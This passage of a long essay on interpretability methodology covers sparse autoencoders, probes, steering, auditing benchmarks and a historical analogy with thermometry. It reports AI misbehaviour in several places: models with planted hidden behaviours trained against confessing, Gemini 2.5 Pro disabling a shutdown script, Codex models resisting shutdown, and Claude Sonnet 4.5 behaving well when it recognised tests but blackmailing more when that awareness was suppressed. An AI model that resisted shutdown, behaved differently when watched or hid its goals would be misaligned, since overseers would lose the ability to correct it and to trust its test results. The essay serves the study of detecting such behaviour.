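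The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. The five tools that did raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. SAEs gave little benefit in any group, but they helped in particular cases. For example, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs without an SAE and in eight of 16 with one, although three other tools did better.

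A failed audit doesn't show that the tool failed. In the audit of the model that cheated on coding tests, the SAE surfaced a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. This is Duhem's problem again, because the agent is another possible cause of the failure. To separate tool failures from agent failures, Sheshadri and colleagues scored the tools' output directly during development, and found that tools which produced accurate evidence often failed to help the agent.

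AuditBench also leaves out half of the original test. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the agent has to make ten guesses each time, so the success rates don't measure how often a tool would raise a false alarm about a model with no planted behaviour. False alarms are a real risk, because the models steered towards honesty often generated confessions to misbehaviour they didn't have.

### Whether a pass carries over to other networks

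Weber's objection to the artificial pulses also applies to planted mechanisms, which may not resemble learned ones. A compiled program, for example, has no equivalent of GPT-2 small's Backup Name Movers unless its author writes one in. A method that fails when a mechanism has backups could therefore score perfectly on compiled programs and miss much of the mechanism in GPT-2 small.

The usual reply is that the test is still worth running because a failure is informative. If a method can't find an algorithm in a simple network, there is little reason to trust it on a more complicated one. This argument works for compiled circuits, which are simpler than learned ones, but it is weaker when nobody knows whether the test case is easier than the real one, as with the 3,200 planted features.

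A better reply is to plant the same behaviour in several ways and see whether the results agree. AuditBench did this with the same set of behaviours and the same underlying model, and the results differed. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but in 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which version best resembles a future model with a fault that its developers didn't intend. They add that planting one narrow behaviour leaves traces in the activations that may make it unusually easy to find. A cautious developer would therefore rely on the lowest success rate, and might treat even that as optimistic.

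Model size causes a similar problem, and here there is direct evidence that a method that passes a test on small models may not work on larger ones. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that label scores clearly separated trained from random transformers with a single layer. Heap and colleagues found relatively low scores for random versions of their smallest models, but the gap between random and trained models narrowed as the models grew. Anyone who had validated the scores on small models would have trusted them on larger ones, where they no longer worked.

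Researchers can meet this objection by repeating the test on a model of the size they care about. Making a random copy of a large model takes almost no compute, although they still have to train an SAE on it. AuditBench shows that they can also plant behaviours in a model with 70 billion parameters. But they can't plant mechanisms that nobody has thought of, and larger models may well contain some. For those, a method's record on planted mechanisms is only indirect evidence, and a researcher would have to look for support in the model itself.

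## The view that findings can support one another

On this view, a conclusion becomes credible when many independent findings would all have to be wrong for it to be false. The chain of supporting claims doesn't have to end at any particular claim. Researchers can start with methods that nobody has fully validated, compare the results, and use disagreements to find out which method is at fault. The interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata has similarly argued that each neuron people understand constrains what the others could be doing.

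Defenders of this view can answer the comparison with a coherent novel by pointing out that a researcher, unlike a novelist, can't choose the result of the next measurement. If researchers keep measuring and correcting their beliefs, a false set of beliefs should become harder to maintain.

### How people made thermometers without a trusted thermometer

The philosopher Hasok Chang described a case of this kind in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A thermometer's scale needs fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature, but people needed a thermometer to check that they do. NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, list early candidates for fixed points, including melting butter, deep cellars and the hottest water in which a person could hold a hand still.

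People got out of this circle in stages. They could feel that boiling water is hotter than snow, which gave them some confidence in the thermoscope, a device that shows heat by the expansion of a fluid but has no numbered scale. They could then use the thermoscope to correct sensation. If someone moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold into the same lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope gives the same reading throughout. Thermoscopes also helped people compare possible fixed points, which made numbered thermometers possible. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Each stage of knowledge builds on the one before, and may correct it, to serve some goal such as precision.

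The boiling point of water needed a lot of correction. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan naturalist, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, and found that it then boiled at 112°C. In 1812, the French chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac reported that water boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel and 100.0°C in a metal one. Steam made a better fixed point than the water itself, because it was only a few tenths of a degree above 100°C even when the water was above 105°C.

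That left the temperatures between and beyond the fixed points. When a mercury thermometer read 50°C, an alcohol one read 44°C and a water one 26°C, although all three agreed at 0°C and 100°C. A thermometer infers a temperature $X$ from something visible, such as the height $Y$ of a column of fluid, using a rule

$$X = f(Y)$$

To test the rule, a researcher would have to know the true values of $X$, which the thermometer is supposed to provide. De Luc tried to get them by mixing hot and cold water and calculating what the mixture's temperature should be. His calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming, an assumption the chemist John Dalton disputed.

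In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers using hardly any theory of heat, by checking whether those of the same type agreed with one another. He called this property comparability. If two thermometers of the same type give different readings in the same conditions, at least one must be wrong. The NYU notes reproduce his results for mercury thermometers made with different glass.

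| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Gap between the mercury readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150°C | 150.40 | 149.80 | 0.60 |
| 250°C | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 350°C | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

Two air thermometers filled to different densities never differed by more than 0.3°C, even near 340°C. Regnault therefore chose air for high temperatures.

He hadn't shown that air thermometers were right. When he filled a thermometer with a different gas, it read about 3°C lower than an air thermometer at 320°C, and comparability can't decide between two types of thermometer that are each consistent. He could also have kept varying the instruments indefinitely. As Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains, he had to judge when the agreement was good enough for further work.

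### Regnault's test applied to sparse autoencoders

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random seeds can be compared like two thermometers of the same type. If both recover the network's own features, they should find the same ones.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the seed, an encouraging early result. But Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, got a different result with larger TopK SAEs, a newer type that keeps only the $k$ strongest features for each activation. They trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. An algorithm then paired the features to make the average similarity as high as possible. They counted a feature as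 shared if its encoder and decoder directions were matched to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Only 42% of the features were shared, and 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

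In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the features that fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature $i$ in one SAE, they estimated the probability of finding it again:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a feature of cosine similarity} \geq 0.7}{95}$$

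A feature counted as stable if $\hat{p}_i$ was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable, and the average $\hat{p}_i$ was about 0.75. This average isn't directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because the model was different, the SAEs were half the size and the matching rule ignored the encoder.

Removing the unstable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable features.

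Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but the subspace they occupied in one SAE closely approximated the subspace in another. One explanation is that an SAE can describe the same subspace with many different sets of directions. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly from every seed, but the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

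This shows the explanation is possible, but the researchers acknowledge it may not account for every unstable feature in GPT-2. The real subspaces also had an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a typical direction's squared length, so some agreement between seeds is expected by chance.

Seed agreement can help distinguish a trained model from a random one, which label scores failed to do in the experiments by Heap and colleagues. On a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automatic labels could still score highly. But SAEs can agree across seeds and still be inaccurate. The older type of SAE, trained with the sparsity penalty, had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, yet explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE of similar sparsity.

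### A procedure for correcting claims about mechanisms

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose a way to organise such corrections, using a preliminary principle, numbered 0, and five others. Many of their examples come from neuroscience.

Principle 0 is that every inference depends on how the researcher measured the network. One example is Zhang and Nanda's comparison of patching methods, in which the choice of corruption and score changed which attention heads appeared to matter.

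Principle 1 is to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. A researcher who finds an interpretable neuron should check whether the computation depends on that neuron, or whether a larger group carries the same information. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode details of a task from a population of neurons after excluding the neurons that individually responded to those details.

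Principle 2 distinguishes information present in a system from information the system uses. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. As with probes, researchers have to intervene to find out which information the system uses.

Principle 3 distinguishes whether a part matters from what it does. When researchers temporarily silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, its song deteriorates immediately, but if they destroy the region, the bird recovers its song. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions, which makes this region's role look larger than it is. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state the operation they think a part performs, then predict which quantities an intervention should and should not change.

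Principle 4 concerns how the parts depend on one another. In mice preparing to move, researchers briefly silenced one side of a motor area, and that side's preparatory activity soon recovered, but it did not recover when they silenced both sides. Either side could therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing only one side could not have shown.

Principle 5 is to look for what stays the same across seeds, models or tasks, and use it to reconsider the choice of unit. Hu and colleagues cite the SAE results as an example. If subspaces are reproducible and single features aren't, a subspace may be the better unit. The researcher then returns to principle 1 with a new hypothesis.

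The procedure has no stopping rule. A study may address only some of the principles, in any order, and principle 5 always allows another round. The NYU notes compare epistemic iteration with Newton's method, a way to solve an equation $f(x) = 0$ by improving a guess:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n - \frac{f(x_n)}{f'(x_n)}$$

A calculation using Newton's method stops when two successive guesses differ by less than a chosen tolerance. An interpretability researcher could similarly stop when another round no longer changes the claim. But Newton's method can fail to converge from a bad first guess, and a claim can stay the same because the researcher keeps repeating the same mistake.

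### Ranking rival explanations

Sometimes two competing explanations remain after further research. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) begin *Evaluating Explanations* with such a case, in which two teams studying the same algorithmic task proposed inconsistent mechanisms for the same model. The paper offers a framework for choosing between explanations, based on several philosophers' accounts of what makes an explanation good.

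An explanation must first meet four conditions. It has to be about the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, trace a chain of causes step by step, and make predictions that could turn out false. Under the framework, researchers compare the remaining explanations by their "explanatory virtues", properties that Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider reliable signs of truth. The table gives some of the main virtues, where $E$ is the explanation, $x$ the data available when researchers devised it, and $k(E)$ its complexity.

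| Virtue | Meaning | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It fits the existing data | $P(x \mid E)$ |
| Co-explanation | It accounts for how findings fit together | $\log \dfrac{P(x \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$ |
| Fruitfulness | It predicts new data | $P(x_{\text{new}} \mid E)$ |
| Simplicity | It needs little to state | Number of entities, length of the description, or length of the shortest program that generates it |
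| Being hard to vary | No small change would improve it | A local maximum of $\log P(x \mid E) - k(E)$ |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles | None given |

Co-explanation comes closest to the idea that findings support one another. Suppose an explanation gives each of two results a probability of 0.5 but implies that they always occur together. The probability of both is then 0.5, twice the 0.25 it would be if they were independent, so the explanation scores $\log 2$. Circuit research does poorly by this standard because researchers usually explain one task at a time, even when the circuits share components.

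Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for deciding between explanations, but don't assign them weights. An explanation is better overall if it is better in some respect and no worse in any other. Otherwise, there may be no best explanation. For example, Wang and colleagues found that a smaller version of the indirect-object circuit, without the Backup Name Movers, was about as faithful as the full version. The smaller version is simpler, but only the full version explains why the network still works with the Name Movers ablated.

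The ranking can also depend on the measure of simplicity a researcher picks. An SAE's sparsity counts only the features active at one time, so a huge SAE can appear simple. Counting the bits needed to describe the activations penalises size as well, because picking a feature from a longer list takes more bits.

Chang also uses virtues of this kind, but to measure progress rather than truth, because he thinks nobody can check how close a theory is to the truth. The history of heat gives his caution some support.

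### Agreement for the wrong reason

In 1821, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used the theory that heat is a fluid, called caloric, to argue for air thermometers. Let $\rho$ be the density of a gas and $c$ the amount of free caloric in each molecule. Laplace argued that the pressure $P$ and the temperature $T$ are

$$P = K_1 \rho^2 c^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad T = K_2 \rho c^2$$

where $K_1$ and $K_2$ are constants. Dividing the first by the second gives

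$$P = \frac{K_1}{K_2}\,\rho T$$

This relation is a good approximation for a gas at ordinary pressures. Caloric doesn't exist, yet the theory was consistent, connected pressure with temperature, and supported the same type of thermometer that Regnault later chose on other grounds. The mistake did little harm to thermometry, which needed only good readings. A similar mistake would matter more in interpretability, where researchers want to know the mechanism.

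Measurements can also agree because they share a condition that nobody has noticed. Steam seemed to have a fixed temperature until 1880–81, when John Aitken showed that it can cool below its usual condensing point without condensing in dust-free air. Earlier experimenters had got consistent results because ordinary air is dusty and none had thought to filter it.

Something similar seems to have happened with SAEs. In 2024, Nikita Balagansky and colleagues reported that they had successfully matched features between SAEs on neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose then learned from Google DeepMind, which had trained those SAEs, that they had all started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the good matches probably depended on the shared seed.

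The studies by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues share assumptions too. Each team trained its SAEs on the same text in the same order, varying only the starting weights, and every SAE represents activations as sums of directions. If a network stores some property along a curve, SAEs with different seeds might all approximate the curve with the same few directions. Those features would be stable even though the linear representation hypothesis was false for that property.

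A simple calculation shows how much damage a shared assumption can do. Suppose a claim is false, and let $s$ be the probability that a shared error makes every method support it anyway. If there is no shared error, let each method have a separate probability $e$ of supporting it by mistake. The probability that all $n$ methods support the false claim is

$$s + (1 - s)\,e^n$$

If $s$ is 0.05 and $e$ is 0.1, the probability that every method used supports the false claim is 14.5% with one method, 6.0% with two, and 5.1% with three. It never falls below 5%, however many methods researchers add. Once the probability is close to 5%, they would learn more by testing the shared assumption than by adding another method that relies on it.

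### What independence requires

Two methods are independent here if one supporting a false claim doesn't make the other more likely to support it. Their agreement can be good evidence even if neither is well established on its own. In the late eighteenth century, the English potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool or measuring the expansion of air. According to the NYU notes, Chang thinks each of these was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement. That agreement was good evidence because cooling and the expansion of air are different physical effects, so an error about one needn't produce the same error about the other.

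Findings from two different tools aren't necessarily independent. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect dangerous requests, then steers the model along the probe's direction and finds that it refuses more often. Steering adds evidence that the direction affects behaviour. But if the probe had learned to detect alarming words instead of danger, steering would use the same wrong direction, and alarming words might well make the model refuse. The researcher could then mistake the refusals for confirmation that the direction represents danger.

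Wang and colleagues provide a better pair of findings as evidence that the three Name Movers copy names to the output. They found these heads by path patching, then checked whether each head's weights would turn the representation of a name into a high score for that name. The two methods make mostly different assumptions.

| Assumption | Path patching | Test of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The altered prompt differs only in what matters for the task | Needed | Not needed |
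| Replacing an activation doesn't put the network in an abnormal state | Needed | Not needed |
| The head attends to the name | Not needed | Needed |
| The head's direct effect on the output is the one that matters | Needed | Needed |
| A single head is the right unit | Needed | Needed |

An unsuitable altered prompt could make path patching pick the wrong heads, but it couldn't change those heads' weights. All three Name Movers scored above 95% on the test of the weights, while the average head scored below 20%. With an average that low, at most 30 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads could score 95% or more. If path patching had chosen three heads at random, the probability that all three would do so is therefore

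$$\frac{30}{144} \times \frac{29}{143} \times \frac{28}{142} \approx 0.008$$

This makes the agreement hard to dismiss as luck, but 0.8% is probably too low. Path patching to the output selects heads that affect the output directly, and such heads may be more likely than average to copy names, whatever their role in this task. A fairer comparison would use heads with similarly large direct effects on other tasks.

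The agreement also can't support the two assumptions in the last rows of the table, because both methods rely on them. To test whether a single head is the right unit, a researcher would need a method that doesn't start from heads. An SAE is one candidate, but its features vary with the random seed, and it assumes linearity.

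## The view that usefulness is the test

When methods share an assumption, researchers can look for outside evidence by using one of them for a practical task and judging the result by a standard that doesn't involve features or circuits. The builder of Collins's laser didn't need a theory of lasers to see that the concrete had vaporised. On this view, a chain of supporting claims may end at such a practical success. If a direction in activation space detects harmful requests that all simpler methods miss, a researcher may stop asking whether it is really the network's own feature.

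The fullest statement of the view is Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In it, Neel Nanda and colleagues explain why their team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, and they summarize their approach as "Just do what works." Their ultimate concern is artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could do most of the mental work people do. Each project starts from a "North Star", a real goal such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. Nobody can study future models yet, so the researchers choose a proxy task with a measurable outcome on a current model. A proxy is good if success on it would make them believe they were closer to the goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as rewording the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe, and develop new ones only when those fail.

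They allow open-ended exploration but limit it, ideally to two weeks, and then look for a task that tests the resulting idea. The task can be as modest as predicting the effect of an intervention, but the prediction shouldn't be only about interpretability's own concepts. They think finding an SAE direction that affects the output and seems to represent awareness of being tested is weaker evidence than finding that steering against such awareness makes a model blackmail people more often.

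In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to permit the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied. They stopped there "because it worked", without ever looking at the model's activations. However, Palisade, a research organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

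### Sparse autoencoders against a linear probe

The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. They came to think they couldn't interpret this number. A perfect reconstruction would have been impressive, but nobody knew what a slightly smaller error would let a researcher do.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), from the same team, therefore tried SAEs on the practical task of detecting users' harmful intent from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They predicted that a probe restricted to a few SAE directions would work better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear probe. If the directions matched the concepts the model uses, such a probe would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

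They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are text meant to get around a model's refusals. Some of the harmless prompts contained alarming text but asked only for something like a word count. The researchers then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and alarming text that the probes had not seen. The scores are AUROCs.

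| Probe | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Linear, on the original SAE's reconstruction | 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower |
| Linear, on the reconstruction of an SAE fine-tuned on chats | 0.002 lower | 0.039 lower |
| About 20 SAE directions | Near perfect | Distinctly worse |
| One SAE direction | Too weak to fit the training prompts | Below the linear probe, though sometimes close |

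The SAE probes did worst on the new kinds of prompt, where Smith and colleagues had expected them to have an advantage. The researchers list several possible reasons. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or it may be one but the SAE has missed those concepts. The SAE may also represent accidental patterns just as well as relevant ones. The researchers were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe here. This is Duhem's problem again, but a pragmatist doesn't have to solve it. Whatever the reason, the linear probe is the better choice for detecting harmful requests, and the team cut back its basic research on SAEs.

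The comparison was not entirely fair to SAEs, because the researchers had used them to prepare the data. In an early run, one of the best SAE directions for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The researchers then noticed that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed such differences before the final comparison, and they admit that the linear probe would presumably have learned these differences too if they had been left in.

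*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with other methods on many datasets. According to Smith and colleagues, SAE probes rarely won, and mostly when many of the labels were wrong or perhaps when data were scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that simpler methods exposed flaws in datasets about as well. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they say that they were "tricked by promising results for SAEs" several times, and that each time the advantage disappeared when they looked harder for a strong baseline. Earlier successes are hard to assess for the same reason. Kantamneni and colleagues note that studies in which SAEs helped to remove bias from classifiers, or to stop a model writing a certain kind of code, each examined one example and used baselines of varying quality.

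In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want the whole field to compare interpretability methods with ordinary techniques such as prompting and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behaviour). They criticise researchers for "grading on a curve", meaning comparing interpretability methods only with one another. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for controlling language models, prompting and fine-tuning often did better than interpretability methods.

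### Hazards that a probe detected and steering did not fix

A probe can be accurate without giving anyone a way to improve the model. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, studied medical triage, in which a model must recognize messages that call for action. Of their 400 messages, 144 described a hazard. Qwen 2.5 7B recommended action for only 65 of these, but a linear probe on its activations separated the hazardous messages from the harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982.

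The researchers then tried to make models act on this information. In Qwen, they steered along the difference between the average activation for hazards it had caught and the average for hazards it had missed, and also along SAE directions. A second model, Steerling-8B, is built to pass its computation through 33,732 labelled concepts, which a researcher can switch on or off.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
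|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: SAE directions | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Only strong steering did appreciably more good than harm, and it still left 60 of the 79 errors uncorrected. Even this result may be optimistic, because the researchers calculated the direction from the same cases they tested it on. In Steerling, switching the hazard concepts off corrected more errors than any other fixed setting the researchers tried, though it ought to make a model notice fewer hazards. Random concepts did about as well, so the corrections probably came from disturbing the model in general.

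The SAE result deserves less weight. Basu and colleagues' SAE used an average of 1,455 directions at a time, which is hardly sparse, and was trained on about 63,000 activations, whereas Heap and colleagues used 100 million tokens of text. Basu and colleagues suggest that the output did not change at all because later layers compensated for the intervention. But replacing a layer's activations with an imperfect reconstruction would normally change at least some of the wording, so the intervention may never have taken effect.

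The conclusion that Qwen "knows" about hazards but fails to act also has problems. Basu and colleagues put the gap at 53 percentage points by subtracting the share of hazards that Qwen caught from the probe's AUROC, but these are different kinds of measure. When both are measured by accuracy, the probe scores 96% and Qwen's answers score 70%. Some of Qwen's answers were also wrongly counted as misses, because the program that scored them searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice to "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better program reduced the number of missed hazards from 79 to 39.

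The probe may also have had an easy task. A doctor wrote 200 of the messages, and 132 of them were hazards, while only 12 of the 200 real patient messages were. A probe that detected only which half a message came from would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe on the first layer scored 0.96, so the network had done little processing before much of the information was available. Scoring the two halves separately would make it clearer how much the probe detected beyond the source of the text.

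Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as an alarm that sends messages to a human reviewer, rather than trying to make the model correct itself. A pragmatist would welcome this, since an alarm can be useful whether or not the model "knows" anything. The alarm would still have to work on messages from another clinic, where the style of the text might no longer indicate which messages contain hazards.

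### Uncovering misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The pragmatists' main success story is a method that used a model's internals to uncover behaviour that ordinary tests had missed. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it for misaligned behaviour, such as blackmail, and measured a rate of 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic made a steering vector for awareness of being tested and subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

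The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did no better, although researchers had hoped they would supply cleaner directions for abstract concepts. More realistic tests might have worked without access to the model's internals, but they are hard to make, partly because the model can recognise text written by a language model.

Among the practical successes since then, a natural language autoencoder led Anthropic's researchers to mistranslated training data in 2026. A pragmatist would ask whether simply searching the data for Russian answers would have found the problem sooner. In AuditBench, by contrast, the best tools for finding planted behaviours worked without access to the model's internals.

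### What a working tool is evidence for

A tool's success so far is not enough to show that it will keep working or that the researcher has correctly described what is inside the network. These two conclusions need different evidence, as the harmful-intent probe illustrates.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The probe detects harmful requests in these datasets | Correct labels and a fair comparison with simpler methods |
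| It will detect them in use | Tests on unfamiliar prompts, including some by people trying to evade it |
| Its direction is the model's own concept of harmful intent | Evidence that the model uses this direction, and that rival descriptions don't fit equally well |

The score of 0.999 is excellent evidence for the first claim. It is some evidence for the second, since the test prompts used new jailbreaks, but it has little bearing on the third.

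Orgad and colleagues are more hopeful about inferring truth from usefulness. They write that practical applications provide evidence that findings "reflect genuine model behavior rather than artifacts". This is right up to a point, and a standard formula shows where the point lies. Let $T$ mean that a description is true and $S$ that a tool based on it succeeds. Then

$$\frac{P(T \mid S)}{P(\neg T \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid T)}{P(S \mid \neg T)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(\neg T)}$$

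A tool's success supports the description only to the extent that the tool would have been less likely to succeed if the description were false. In Steerling, random concepts corrected at least as many errors as hazard concepts did, so those corrections are not evidence that the concepts are labelled correctly. The same caution applies to fact editing, where Korznikov and colleagues found that partly randomised SAEs performed as well as ordinary ones.

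Steering has a further weakness. Suppose that a model's tendency to refuse a request depends on its activation $\mathbf{h}$ only through $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h}$, where $\mathbf{w}$ is the direction to which the later layers respond. A researcher adds $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ to the activation, the model refuses more often, and the researcher labels $\mathbf{v}$ "dangerous request". Now let $\mathbf{u}$ be any direction perpendicular to $\mathbf{w}$. Then

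$$\alpha\,\mathbf{w} \cdot (\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{u}) = \alpha\,\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v}$$

so steering with $\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{u}$ has exactly the same effect on refusals. Activations in Qwen 2.5 7B consist of 3,584 numbers, which leaves 3,583 independent ways to change $\mathbf{v}$ without changing the result. And $\mathbf{w}$ itself might track alarming words rather than danger. Real networks aren't this simple, and an unsuitable $\mathbf{u}$ would often disturb something else. Orgad and colleagues' requirement that an intervention leave unrelated behaviour intact would therefore eliminate many of the alternatives, though not those whose side effects nobody has tested for.

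This doesn't matter to someone who only wants more refusals and can count them, but it matters for Sonnet 4.5 because Anthropic wanted to know how the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test. If the vector combined awareness of being tested with an inclination to behave well, subtracting it would remove both, and the 8% could be misbehaviour that the steering caused. The Google DeepMind team mention a confounder of this kind in a footnote. They don't think it explains the result, but they say researchers have to check for it.

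The check is more important because Lindsey's team found several vectors that completely stopped the model from mentioning that it might be in a test, but some of them didn't lead to blackmail. Stopping these remarks therefore isn't enough to establish that a vector reveals how the model would normally behave. The researchers also couldn't choose the vector that produced the most blackmail, since that would favour vectors that themselves cause blackmail. The tool's usefulness here depends on whether the description of the vector is true, so its usefulness can't prove that description.

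### When a proxy stops tracking the goal

The Google DeepMind team give their own example of how a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect score on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives people strategically. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim for it. They recommend continuing to ask how the proxy might diverge from the goal, testing on different data, and replacing the proxy when it no longer fits.

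This is sensible advice, but it rests on the assumption that the proxy resembles the real problem. Researchers have measured only that the method works on the proxy, so a critic can still ask what supports the assumption. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies as an open problem. Joshi and colleagues argue that causal inference can help, because it requires researchers to specify the conditions under which success on a proxy should carry over to the real problem.

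Pragmatists can answer that they don't need certainty about the proxy. A method that suppresses awareness of testing in Sonnet 4.5 is more likely to work on the next model than one that has never suppressed it in any model, and researchers can test it again when the next model arrives. Pragmatists accept incomplete understanding for the same reason. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda, wrote that identifying 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, should help as long as other techniques fill the gaps. How much it helps depends on which concepts are missing. If a method tends to miss rare concepts, as SAEs did in Korznikov and colleagues' test with planted features, the missing 10% may include what a safety researcher is looking for.

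Other critics think that demanding measurable success will direct research towards the wrong things. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that requiring researchers to beat methods that ignore a model's internals selects for work that beats those methods rather than work that produces understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the practical value of their theories before developing them.

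The Google DeepMind team concede that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, and they want some researchers to pursue it. But they expect too many to choose it, because many enjoy that work most. The case of Sonnet 4.5 supports both sides. It started without a proxy task, when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in ordinary use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking an idea at the end, but not particularly helpful before then. The team reply that his group has unusually good judgment and early access to new models, so most researchers shouldn't expect the same results from the same freedom.

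### Questions with no outcome to measure

People had labelled the prompts, so researchers could see when the harmful-intent probe failed. But nobody can label a new model as having or lacking a dangerous goal that it hasn't yet acted on. Orgad and colleagues themselves say that making credible claims about the absence of dangerous mechanisms remains a largely unsolved problem, even for models whose weights are public.

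One reply is to create the missing outcome by planting a goal in a model, as auditing tests do. The Google DeepMind team consider this a useful but far from perfect proxy, because investigators in the best-known exercise could find the goal by searching the training data for obviously suspicious documents. Another reply is to imitate the difficulty. Researchers may one day be unable to judge a superhuman model's output, so they could practise on a current model whose output only a weaker model is allowed to read.

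The team thinks researchers should usually postpone work on questions for which no suitable models exist yet. For example, future models might reason in lists of numbers instead of words, which would make deception in their reasoning very hard to detect. The team thinks nobody knows enough about those models to choose a good proxy. A research group can wait, but a developer who already has such a model and must decide whether to release it would have no record of success to rely on.

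## The view that the assumptions should be proved or built in

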